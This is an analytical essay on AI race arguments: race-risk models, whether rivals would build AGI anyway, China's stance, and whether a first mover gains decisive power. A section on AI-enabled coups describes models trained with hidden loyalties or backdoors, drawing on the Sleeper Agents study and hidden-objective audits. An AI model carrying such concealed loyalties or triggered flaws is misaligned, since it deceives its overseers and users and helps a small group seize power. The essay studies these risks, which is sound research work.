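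| Situation | Length of the period, months | Risk of catastrophe, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75 |
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 | 81 |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 | 6 |

The risk levels are illustrative. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a judgement by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and adjusts the model until three racing labs reproduce it. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. Gan also assumes that extra labs do not add danger at a given speed. If each lab does add its own danger, the labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

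One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of three labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others slow only a little and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If every lab raises the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk falls only to about 54 per cent, because the labs also speed up. For this reason Gan expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies voluntarily accepted safety audits but no limit on speed.

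### The case for fewer racers

These results provide the best race-based argument for concentration. In the simple game with v at 0.5, four developers all hurry, and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If they merge into two, both can stay careful, and the risk falls to 10 per cent. If they merge into one, it has no rival and so no reason to hurry. Gan's figures fall from 75 to 53 per cent when three labs become two, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

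Human error makes the case stronger, because a developer that hurries beats careful ones, so only one has to misjudge the danger. If each developer has an independent 20 per cent chance of badly underestimating the danger and hurrying as a result, the chance that at least one does so is 36 per cent with two developers and 59 per cent with four.

But this is an argument for having few companies, and the models treat each company as a single decision-maker. The equations are the same whether a founder, a board of trustees or an elected assembly makes the choice. Merging the American developers would also leave the Chinese ones in the race. If the merger resulted in two national champions that feared each other twice as much as the separate companies had, the product en might not fall.

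An enforceable common rule is also one way to calm a race without reducing the number of racers. In Gan's formula, three labs under a common rule would accept a month's delay for 0.25 per cent, the same as a single lab would. Enforcing the rule would therefore bring the same safety as a monopoly.

Sharing the winnings can also make mutual care stable. Suppose that v, the value of losing safely, is 0.2, which is too low for mutual care, and the winner must give the loser 15 per cent of the prize. Winning is then worth 0.85 and losing safely 0.35, or 41 per cent as much. This is above the threshold of a third, so mutual care becomes stable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model by Armstrong and colleagues to study a commitment to share winnings. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe another bargain, in which the laggard gives up one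 kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards for winning are high, however, this bargain works only for some sizes of gap between the leader and the laggard.

### Power, newcomers and mistakes

The models count any safe win as a success, whatever the winner does next. Suppose that a safe outcome in which several developers survive and check one another is worth 1 to the public, and a safe win by a sole developer is worth w. One careful developer then gives the public an expected value of 0.9w, and four hasty ones give it 0.6. The riskier race is therefore better for the public if w is below 2/3, meaning that an unchecked winner would take or waste more than a third of what the public could have had. This assumes that rivals survive the race. If the winner of a four-way race would be equally unchecked, having fewer developers is still better.

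Even a developer without rivals may take more risk than the public would want. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as the firms' lost profits, and Gan counts only the labs' losses. The common rule that leaves a 6 per cent risk of catastrophe suits the labs best, and people who would share the catastrophe but not the profits might choose a slower one.

These models also fix the number of racers, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began as newcomers. Suppose v is 0.5 and two careful incumbents think a hasty newcomer may join them. If it does, an incumbent gets 0.3 by staying careful and 0.45 by hurrying, the same payoffs as against a hasty rival. If the incumbents put the chance of this above one in three, each does better by hurrying. The cost of compute keeps most newcomers out, but a merged developer that slowed down would give them more time to catch up. Such a developer might need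 legal protection from competition, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents' profits.

Developers may also underestimate the risk. A developer that puts the danger of haste at 15 per cent, when it is really 40 per cent, will hurry even if its rival is careful, unless v is above 0.89. People who think the danger is small are the most likely to start AI companies and the least likely to leave them, so a merger could easily leave one of them in charge. Customers would then have no safer competitor to switch to.

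Mistakes about rivals can start a race that neither side needs. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. It discovered the error in 1961, when it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Fear of a German atomic bomb had similarly driven the Manhattan Project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

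## The first premise: someone will build it anyway

Einstein supported work on the bomb because he thought that Germany might well build one whatever Americans did. Premise 1 makes a similar claim about advanced AI, but people who say that someone will build it anyway can mean different things:

- advanced AI is physically possible, so somebody will build it some day;
- somebody will build it soon;
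- if this developer stays out, somebody else will build it just as soon and in much the same form.

The premise that someone will build advanced AI anyway can help justify a developer's work only if it means that others would build it even if that developer stayed out. A technology can be possible without anyone supplying it. Supersonic airliners first carried passengers in the 1970s, and engineers still know how to make them, but no airline has flown one since Concorde retired in 2003.

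Many experts think that advanced AI is close. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 specialists gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they add that many now expect AGI within a decade. But forecasts like these usually assume that the leading companies will keep working on AI, so they can't show what would happen if one of those companies stopped.

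### George the chemist

Arms dealers and weapons scientists have long used the same excuse. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the research will continue and the job will go to a man who would pursue it with more zeal.

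If only results count, George should take the job. Williams thought this conclusion was reached too quickly, because it treats George as a means to the best outcome without properly considering his own commitments. In Williams's view, people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do if they refuse.

A company that calls its product dangerous, and builds it so that nobody more reckless gets there first, is in much the same position as George. But George keeps the zealous man out by taking the laboratory's only vacancy, whereas a new AI company joins the others and displaces nobody. George also does good by working slowly, which a frontier developer has much less room to do because it would soon lose its place at the frontier.

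Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), gave consequences more weight than Williams did but still found the excuse weaker than it looks. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but the village goes hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total. He accepted that the excuse can be sound when somebody else really would do the same, but thought that people use it too readily and overlook side effects, such as their influence on others.

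### What staying out would change

Let H be the expected harm if this developer builds advanced AI, and suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody else would build the same thing if it did not. The expected harm is then:

- if it builds: H
- if it stays out: 0.9 × H

Staying out removes a tenth of the harm. If the technology had a 20 per cent chance of killing a million people, H would be 200,000 expected deaths, and staying out would save 20,000 lives on average. A delay could save more. If the replacement came a year later and the extra year of safety research made the technology 10 per cent less dangerous, the expected harm would fall to 0.9 × 0.9 × H, or 0.81H.

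The same calculation applies to the benefits, so if the developer stayed out, the world would also lose a tenth of them and get the rest later. To cancel the gain from staying out, the replacement would have to be 11 per cent more dangerous than the developer it replaced, or 23 per cent if the delay is counted.

But the chance that someone else would build it is not by itself a reason to build. Even if a rival would certainly and immediately take a developer's place, building and staying out would lead to equal harm. The developer needs a further reason to build, such as the benefits or the claim in premise 3 that it would do better than its rivals.

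### How sound reasoning can start a race

Suppose five developers would each prefer to stop building advanced AI if all the others did. Each thinks that every one of its four rivals has a 44 per cent chance of continuing, and that they decide independently. The chance that all four stop is 0.56⁴, or about 10 per cent. Each developer is therefore about 90 per cent sure that somebody else will continue, even though it thinks each rival is more likely to stop than not. So all five continue, and each becomes more confident that somebody will build advanced AI anyway when it sees its rivals still working on it.

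None of the five has reasoned badly, and each can truthfully say that the others would have continued without it. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this kind of defense fails, because an act that makes no difference alone can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together do harm. Developers also change one another's estimates. OpenAI's founders meant it as a counterweight to Google, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later came to distrust OpenAI.

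Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument about states. They begin with a table of payoffs in which racing is always the better choice, then revise it to allow for the dangers of a race and for doubts about whether the winner would dominate. In the revised version, each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

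These numbers give restraint less support than that suggests. If p is the chance that the rival races, then:

- racing is worth 3 − 2p
- holding back is worth 3 − 3p

If a state's choice doesn't affect its rival's, racing is better whenever there is any chance that the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on the further claim that a state's racing makes its rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 30 per cent chance of racing against a state that holds back. Holding back is then worth 2.1, and racing is worth less than that if it raises the rival's chance of racing above 45 per cent.

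Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact payoffs, but any payoffs in this order raise the same question of how much one side's conduct affects the other's. They take no stand on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no rival is certain to do so.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

American politicians usually name China as the rival that will race regardless. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators from both parties at a hearing in May 2025, including the Republican Ted Cruz, who said that "America has to beat China in the AI race".

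Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, writes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out their evidence in The Wire China the same year. Most of China's influential policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was close, and the leadership had not made it a national priority. Government plans focused on getting businesses to adopt AI, partly to move the economy away from low-cost exports, and there was no sign of major investment in a state AGI project. They concluded that the race to AGI was between American companies.

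Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* brings the case up to 2026. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted move to centralize the country's compute, which a serious state project would require. The article cites a New Yorker report that Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it is not an independent check on his view.

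The best contrary evidence comes from Chinese companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Alibaba among the companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence, and cites a Bloomberg report that its chief executive now calls AGI its primary objective. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build AGI. *Transformer* replies that these companies spend a fraction of what Western laboratories do, noting that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in all while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a start-up, whereas Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

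The evidence on state policy is more mixed. In its five-year plan, released in March 2026, China says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, but it does put AGI in a national plan. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes China's rise in AI as a broad national effort that includes state-backed industrial policy. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of finance for the AI industry over five years, though this money could pay for factory robots as well as AGI. Weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the movement of talent between countries as a sign that no race is under way, and the reported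 travel advice is some evidence against that.

The United States does not consistently act like a country in an all-out race either. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that ended the presumption against exporting H200-class chips to eligible users in China and introduced case-by-case review. A government convinced that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world would be very unlikely to consider allowing sales of chips that could help its rival get there first.

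On balance, the Chinese state does not seem to be racing to AGI, but several Chinese companies are trying to build it with the chips they can get. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing, though they judge by what it says and does in public. Premise 1 can hold even if no government is racing, because it requires only that another capable company would carry on, as Anthropic and Google would if OpenAI stopped. The evidence about China matters most when the American government considers restraining all American companies at once.

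### The German bomb and the missile gap

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had a uranium project by 1939. By mid-1942 its leaders had decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb. That August, the US Army set up the Manhattan Project. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

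The American effort also sped up a rival program that did exist, the Soviet one. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, which he took as a sign that they were secretly working on a bomb. Spies later passed on American designs, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. It would almost certainly have built a bomb anyway, but probably a year or two later and to a different design.

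The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 was a mistake about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The Soviet Union was building long-range missiles, and in October 1957 it used one of its rockets to launch the first satellite, Sputnik. But it had only a small fraction of the missiles that the US Air Force had predicted. The air force had an interest in a large estimate because it wanted money for its own missiles and bombers. John F. Kennedy also campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs had largely ended the argument by September 1961.

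Western observers may have made similar mistakes about Chinese AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that they have overestimated its progress. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, some called it a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply. Later analysis suggested that a simple extrapolation of scaling laws could have predicted the model's performance. The paper therefore recommends that any government AGI project devote significant intelligence resources to assessing China's actual progress.

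Still, today's rivals are easier to measure. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's models, whereas no American could test a Soviet missile. The larger uncertainty is what the Chinese companies would do if the leading companies stopped.

### If one company left

A defender of the race argument can accept this history and reply that the rivals in AI plainly exist. If Anthropic shut down tomorrow, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX would continue, and so would Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. They would pick up Anthropic's customers and many of its researchers. Google and SpaceX would get back the computing power that Anthropic now rents from them, and could use it to train competing models. Advanced AI might be delayed by a few months, or not at all. With so many competitors, the chance that another company would build it looks closer to 99 per cent than to 90.

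Know-how also spreads quickly. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese efforts are "doggedly in pursuit", and Chinese laboratories could probably follow closely if American ones achieved superintelligence. Even critics of the race argument, writing in Lawfare, call AI knowledge "leaky" because rivals rapidly copy it and distil it by training their own models on another model's answers.

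The reply shows that no single company could prevent advanced AI by leaving. It is weaker on timing, because a follower that copies the leader would be slower without it. Suppose a leader would reach some level of ability in 24 months. A follower would take 30 months if it could learn from the leader's models, but 42 if it had to make the discoveries itself. If the leader left, AI would reach that level 18 months later, rather than the 6 months by which the follower trails the leader. A leader speeds up its rivals more when know-how leaks more easily. But this applies mainly to a company well ahead of the others, and today several are close together. In Gan's model of three laboratories, one slowing down alone removed about a quarter of the risk. With seven or eight laboratories, the effect would presumably be smaller.

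The reply also doesn't justify founding another developer, since a newcomer adds to the race without removing anybody from it. A company also can't cite its domestic rivals as a reason to oppose a law that would bind them too, so opponents of regulation tend to bring in China. Transformer describes a campaign against SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024 that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". This shifts the argument from American competitors, who are clearly determined to build advanced AI, to a Chinese race for which there is much less evidence.

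### Who gains from inevitability

The belief that nobody can stop advanced AI is convenient for the people building it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine, O'Sullivan calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". He writes that when executives say we can't stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". He argues that they present AI as a natural force when it results from human decisions about money and attention.

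He also thinks that a forecast of AGI in five to 20 years suits the companies, because it is near enough to justify huge investment but far enough away to delay accountability. Investors then fund what they believe is coming, researchers follow the money, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies, all of which helps make the forecast come true.

The claim that someone will build advanced AI anyway may be true even if it is convenient. O'Sullivan points out that researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since at least the mid-twentieth century. Those failed predictions are weak evidence about today's systems, because AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, as Rendall and colleagues note.

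O'Sullivan's point about money is better. Frontier AI costs so much that it depends on investors' confidence, so a developer that tells them advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does is helping to raise the money to build it. He is also right that different choices would produce different futures, but he means the choices of governments, universities and investors as well as companies. One company's executives could agree with all of this and still be right that the others would carry on without them.

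## The second premise: whoever is first gains lasting power

If one company left the race and the others carried on, somebody would still come first. How much that matters depends on what the winner gets. On the strong reading of premise 2, the winner gets a decisive lead, an advantage in AI large enough to override all rivals. Such a lead must be both large and lasting. A company whose AI was far better than anyone else's for only two weeks could hardly turn it into wealth or weapons before the others caught up, while one that stayed slightly ahead for ten years might get very rich and still be unable to override anybody.

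### From a small lead to a decisive one

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, which would design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom turned this into an argument about power in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he described the speed of the process with a simple ratio:

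rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty

Effort here means the amount and quality of work that goes into improving the system, and difficulty means how much work each further improvement takes. At first people supply the effort. Once the system does most of the work on its own successors, effort rises with its ability, and progress may speed up.

Bostrom thought that if AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in hours or days, the front-runner would probably get a decisive lead, because no rival would be close enough to begin the same transition in time. If it took decades, a decisive lead would be unlikely, because rivals could copy the front-runner's methods or hire its staff. If it took months or a few years, either outcome would be possible.

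Better software alone does not defeat an army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a technology explosion and an industrial explosion in addition to the one in AI. The strong reading of the premise needs something like these further steps, in which the leader's AI invents things and factories then build them. Each step gives rivals and governments time to react.

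The holder of a decisive lead must also be willing to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it neither subdued the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb. Bostrom discusses this case and lists reasons a human group might hold back, such as doubt about whether a plan would work, quarrels within the group, and the cost in lives. He expects a superintelligence to have fewer such reasons, but a company's leaders would still be people, at least at first.

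### What six months is worth

Suppose AI already does the research at two companies, and one is six months ahead. Both follow the same path, and each doubles its AI's ability in the first year. Growth after that depends on how the difficulty of further progress changes. If difficulty rises as fast as ability, the two cancel out and ability grows by the same amount each month. If difficulty stays the same, ability keeps doubling every year. If difficulty falls as ability rises, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so doublings take 12 months, then six, then three.

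The table gives the leader's ability divided by the follower's. No agreed scale of AI ability exists, so the units are invented.

| Difficulty of further progress | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with ability | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| Stays the same | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Falls with ability | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2 | 7 |

The follower is always six months behind, but the gap in ability can shrink, stay the same or grow ever faster. In the bottom row, the formula gives infinite ability at month 24, but something, probably a shortage of chips or electricity, would break the pattern before then. The top row is more surprising for anyone repeating the argument secondhand, because the lead fades even though recursive self-improvement is under way there too.

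Copying reduces the gap further. If, from month 6, the follower can repeat the leader's progress 25 per cent faster than the leader made it, the follower gains three months a year. In the bottom row, the leader's AI would then be 2.75 times as able as the follower's at month 23, instead of seven times. A leader could widen its lead in calendar time only with some further advantage, such as faster access to new chips.

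### How long leads have lasted

So far, leads have been short. Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, kept its lead for unusually long, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on a popular ranking by users about a year later. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek published a comparable open-weight model four months later.

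Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2024 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it estimated an average lag of about three months. The methods differ, so the lag may not have shrunk that much. A model can also match the leader on tests and still do worse at long, messy work. But on either estimate, anyone with enough chips can run a model close to the frontier within a year or so.

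Better methods also let developers with less compute catch up. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore match the leader's current model after about 25 months at the slow end of that range, or seven months at the fast end, if it learned the better methods. The range is wide enough to support quite different views about how long a lead in compute lasts.

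A rival could catch up faster by stealing the leading model's parameters. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the largest open models take up around one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy at a gigabit per second. Training such a model can take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. A thief would still need far more chips to run millions of copies or to train the next model.

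There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this record. Public releases can hide a lead, since a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. The record also comes entirely from years when people did most of the research. Cotra worries that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of the same few months could become a very large difference in ability.

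### How far AI speeds up AI research

A company could automate most of its research and still not go much faster. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of s, the whole job speeds up by:

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If AI did 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole would run about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80 per cent instantly, research could run at most five times as fast, because the remaining fifth would take as long as before. Much of that fifth is likely to be waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, which skilled programmers can't speed up much.

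A speed-up of 3.6 would still matter, because six months at that pace equals about 21 months of progress at the old one. The follower would be that far behind until its own AI was good enough to give it the same speed-up.

Measurements of the real speed-up are harder to trust than the formula. The nearest thing to a clean experiment dates from early 2025, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave 16 experienced developers 246 programming tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. With AI the tasks took 19 per cent longer, although the developers thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Coding tools have improved enormously since, so the 19 per cent figure doesn't describe current tools. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is a better reason for caution, because much of the evidence for acceleration in 2026 comes from people inside AI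 companies judging their own work.

Some of these people are well placed to know. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking for himself. Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, also wrote that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Amodei's claim that recursive self-improvement has begun fits with this, but it is compatible with any row of the table above, because each step could make the next one easier or harder. On present evidence, a decisive lead looks possible but far from certain, and a company now a few months ahead can't know whether it would get one.

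### What a company with a decisive lead could do

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use such a lead to take over a country. The three writers are researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. Their paper considers three ways AI would make a coup easier.

Most basically, leaders would need fewer people. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Autonomous weapons built to obey one commander would carry out such an order. AI workers could also keep the economy running through a general strike, so the public would lose its main peaceful means of resistance. The new ruler could later do without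 the supporters who had helped him.

AI could also weaken employees' power over the people who run their company. OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back as chief executive in 2023 by threatening to leave, and staff could use the same threat to restrain a chief executive. If AI did most of the research, that threat would be much less effective.

Hidden loyalties would let a group prepare a coup without anyone noticing. A model could appear to obey the law and its customers while favouring one person at critical moments. Davidson and colleagues think heads of AI projects are the most dangerous source of such loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced most staff with AI could instruct it to build a secret loyalty into the next model, which would pass the loyalty on to its successors. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes a scenario in which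 a chief executive does this through several generations of models, then gets the government to force competitors into mergers and uses AI to steer public debate.

Some of the technical steps are feasible on a small scale. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Inspection can uncover a hidden aim, however. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. Outsiders looking for a hidden loyalty will probably need access to the model's parameters or training data, which a chief executive plotting to seize power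 would have strong reason to refuse.

The remaining danger is that a company could keep its best models for itself and use them to plan, persuade, break into computer systems or design weapons, while everyone else relied on older ones. Cotra thinks a company with a vast workforce of superintelligent AI might develop weapons that threatened the US military. If the company sold the AI instead, the police and the armed forces might come to depend on a single supplier, and they would have no comparable AI for checking whose orders its models followed.

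Davidson and colleagues assume AI systems better than top human experts in weapons development, strategy and cyberattack. A company with such systems would still depend on people and buildings, including data centres that need a country's land and electricity. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing power from competitors, who could cut it off if they realised in time what was happening. A company acting alone would therefore need secrecy, extraordinary speed or a friendly government.

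### Wealth, lobbying and elections

The company that is first could also gain power gradually and legally. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which companies use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and favourable policies make them wealthier. The paper adds that governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed the citizens' work and taxes. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Rose Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, a version in which elections still take place but a handful of people effectively make the political decisions that matter.

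No company is close to that yet. *Extreme power concentration*, by the same group, points out that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's output. One per cent would be roughly $1.2 trillion a year, about 18 times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. If Anthropic kept growing at 45 per cent a quarter, it would reach that in about two years. The supply of chips would probably prevent this, but a company's small share today doesn't mean its share will stay small for long.

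In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent $11 million on lobbying in Washington, more than ten times as much as in 2023, according to Mother Jones (2026). Meta alone spent more than the three largest American oil and gas companies combined.

They and their investors also paid for campaigns in the November 2026 congressional elections, largely through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI groups had spent about $78.5 million on federal candidates as of the 20 October filings, according to a CNBC count cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Of that, about $34 million came from Leading the Future, a network that opposes separate rules in each state, and about $39 million came from groups that want stronger safeguards.

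A few people supplied much of the money. Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife together gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). On the other side, Anthropic backs a network called Public First. Amodei gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that the money did not go to election campaigns, according to Arab 48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), which relays an investigation by The Intercept. So voters who wanted tighter rules for AI companies relied partly on one of those companies to fund the campaign.

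The spending achieved surprisingly little. The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, who had written a state law on AI safety, was a candidate. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, which was allied with a rival developer to Anthropic, spent $8.3 million against him, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him. He lost by 35 per cent to 39. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that two pro-industry committees spent $4.8 million in South Carolina supporting Senator Darline Graham, who lost in November. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost.

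Voters seem to dislike money from AI super PACs. In a Data for Progress survey of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less inclined to back a candidate. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the networks changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. This counts against the slow route, at least while the public is paying attention.

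But the sums were small relative to both total fundraising and the wealth of the people involved. The $78.5 million was about half a per cent of the more than $16 billion that all sides raised for the elections. The Brockmans' $25 million was less than a thousandth of Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI. Musk's fortune stood at $830 billion in March 2026, so 2 per cent of it would have matched the total raised by all sides. A losing campaign can also discourage other politicians from proposing rules, and election results don't measure that effect.

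### Forethought's estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus 2026), written for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Someone who thought there was a 40 per cent chance of both conditions being met would put the overall chance of such a small group gaining control in this way at about 9 per cent. If the systems did not do as intended, the few people in charge might lose control along with everybody else.

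Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent. Heads of government play a part in more than half of the risk. In the two likeliest routes, either an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or the leader of a democratic government joins forces with a top AI company. Company leaders are involved in more than that 8 per cent, because the second of these routes also includes one as a partner.

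The estimates rest largely on judgement, because they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can keep the numbers consistent with each other, but it can't make them accurate. The ranges are wide, and a reader who disagrees by a factor of two has no data to settle the matter.

nonplus's figure for companies is low because nonplus expects a company's own government to notice its growing strength and to be able to step in. Governments have police, courts and armies, and they can cut off a data centre's power, but they must notice in time and want to act. Barnett includes company influence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He classes it as reversible, but he thinks it worsens society's dependence on AI, which is hard to reverse, and makes states more likely to refuse international inspections. A government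 would have the legal power to intervene but good reasons not to if its army ran on one company's models and its ruling party took that company's donations.

Other experts also take the danger seriously, though they answered a broader question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in several rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The panel estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that the centralization of power would cause catastrophic harm within five years, even with practical safeguards in place. But the definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and many of the experts may therefore have been thinking of something well short of a takeover.

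### The dilemma

Suppose that there is a chance d that the first developer gets a decisive lead. Let a world in which nobody has one be worth m, a world under this developer g, and a world under its rival r. Then:

- the gain from this developer winning instead of its rival is d × (g − r)
- the gain from nobody getting a decisive lead, compared with this developer getting one, is d × (m − g)

If m is 1, g is 0.7 and r is 0.4, both gains are 0.03 when d is 10 per cent and 0.24 when d is 80 per cent. A stronger premise 2 therefore makes it more important, in the same proportion, both to beat the rival and to prevent any small group from winning. If premise 2 is weak, neither matters much, so fear of losing is a poor reason to accept a serious risk of disaster.

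The leading developers acknowledge this danger when they talk about power in general. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that Altman named "one person or company or country" becoming far too powerful as one of his two great fears, and said that several competing AI efforts would be much better for the world. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes a September 2026 CBS interview in which Amodei said that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, which, like Altman's preference for several competing efforts, is hard to reconcile with one company winning the race outright.

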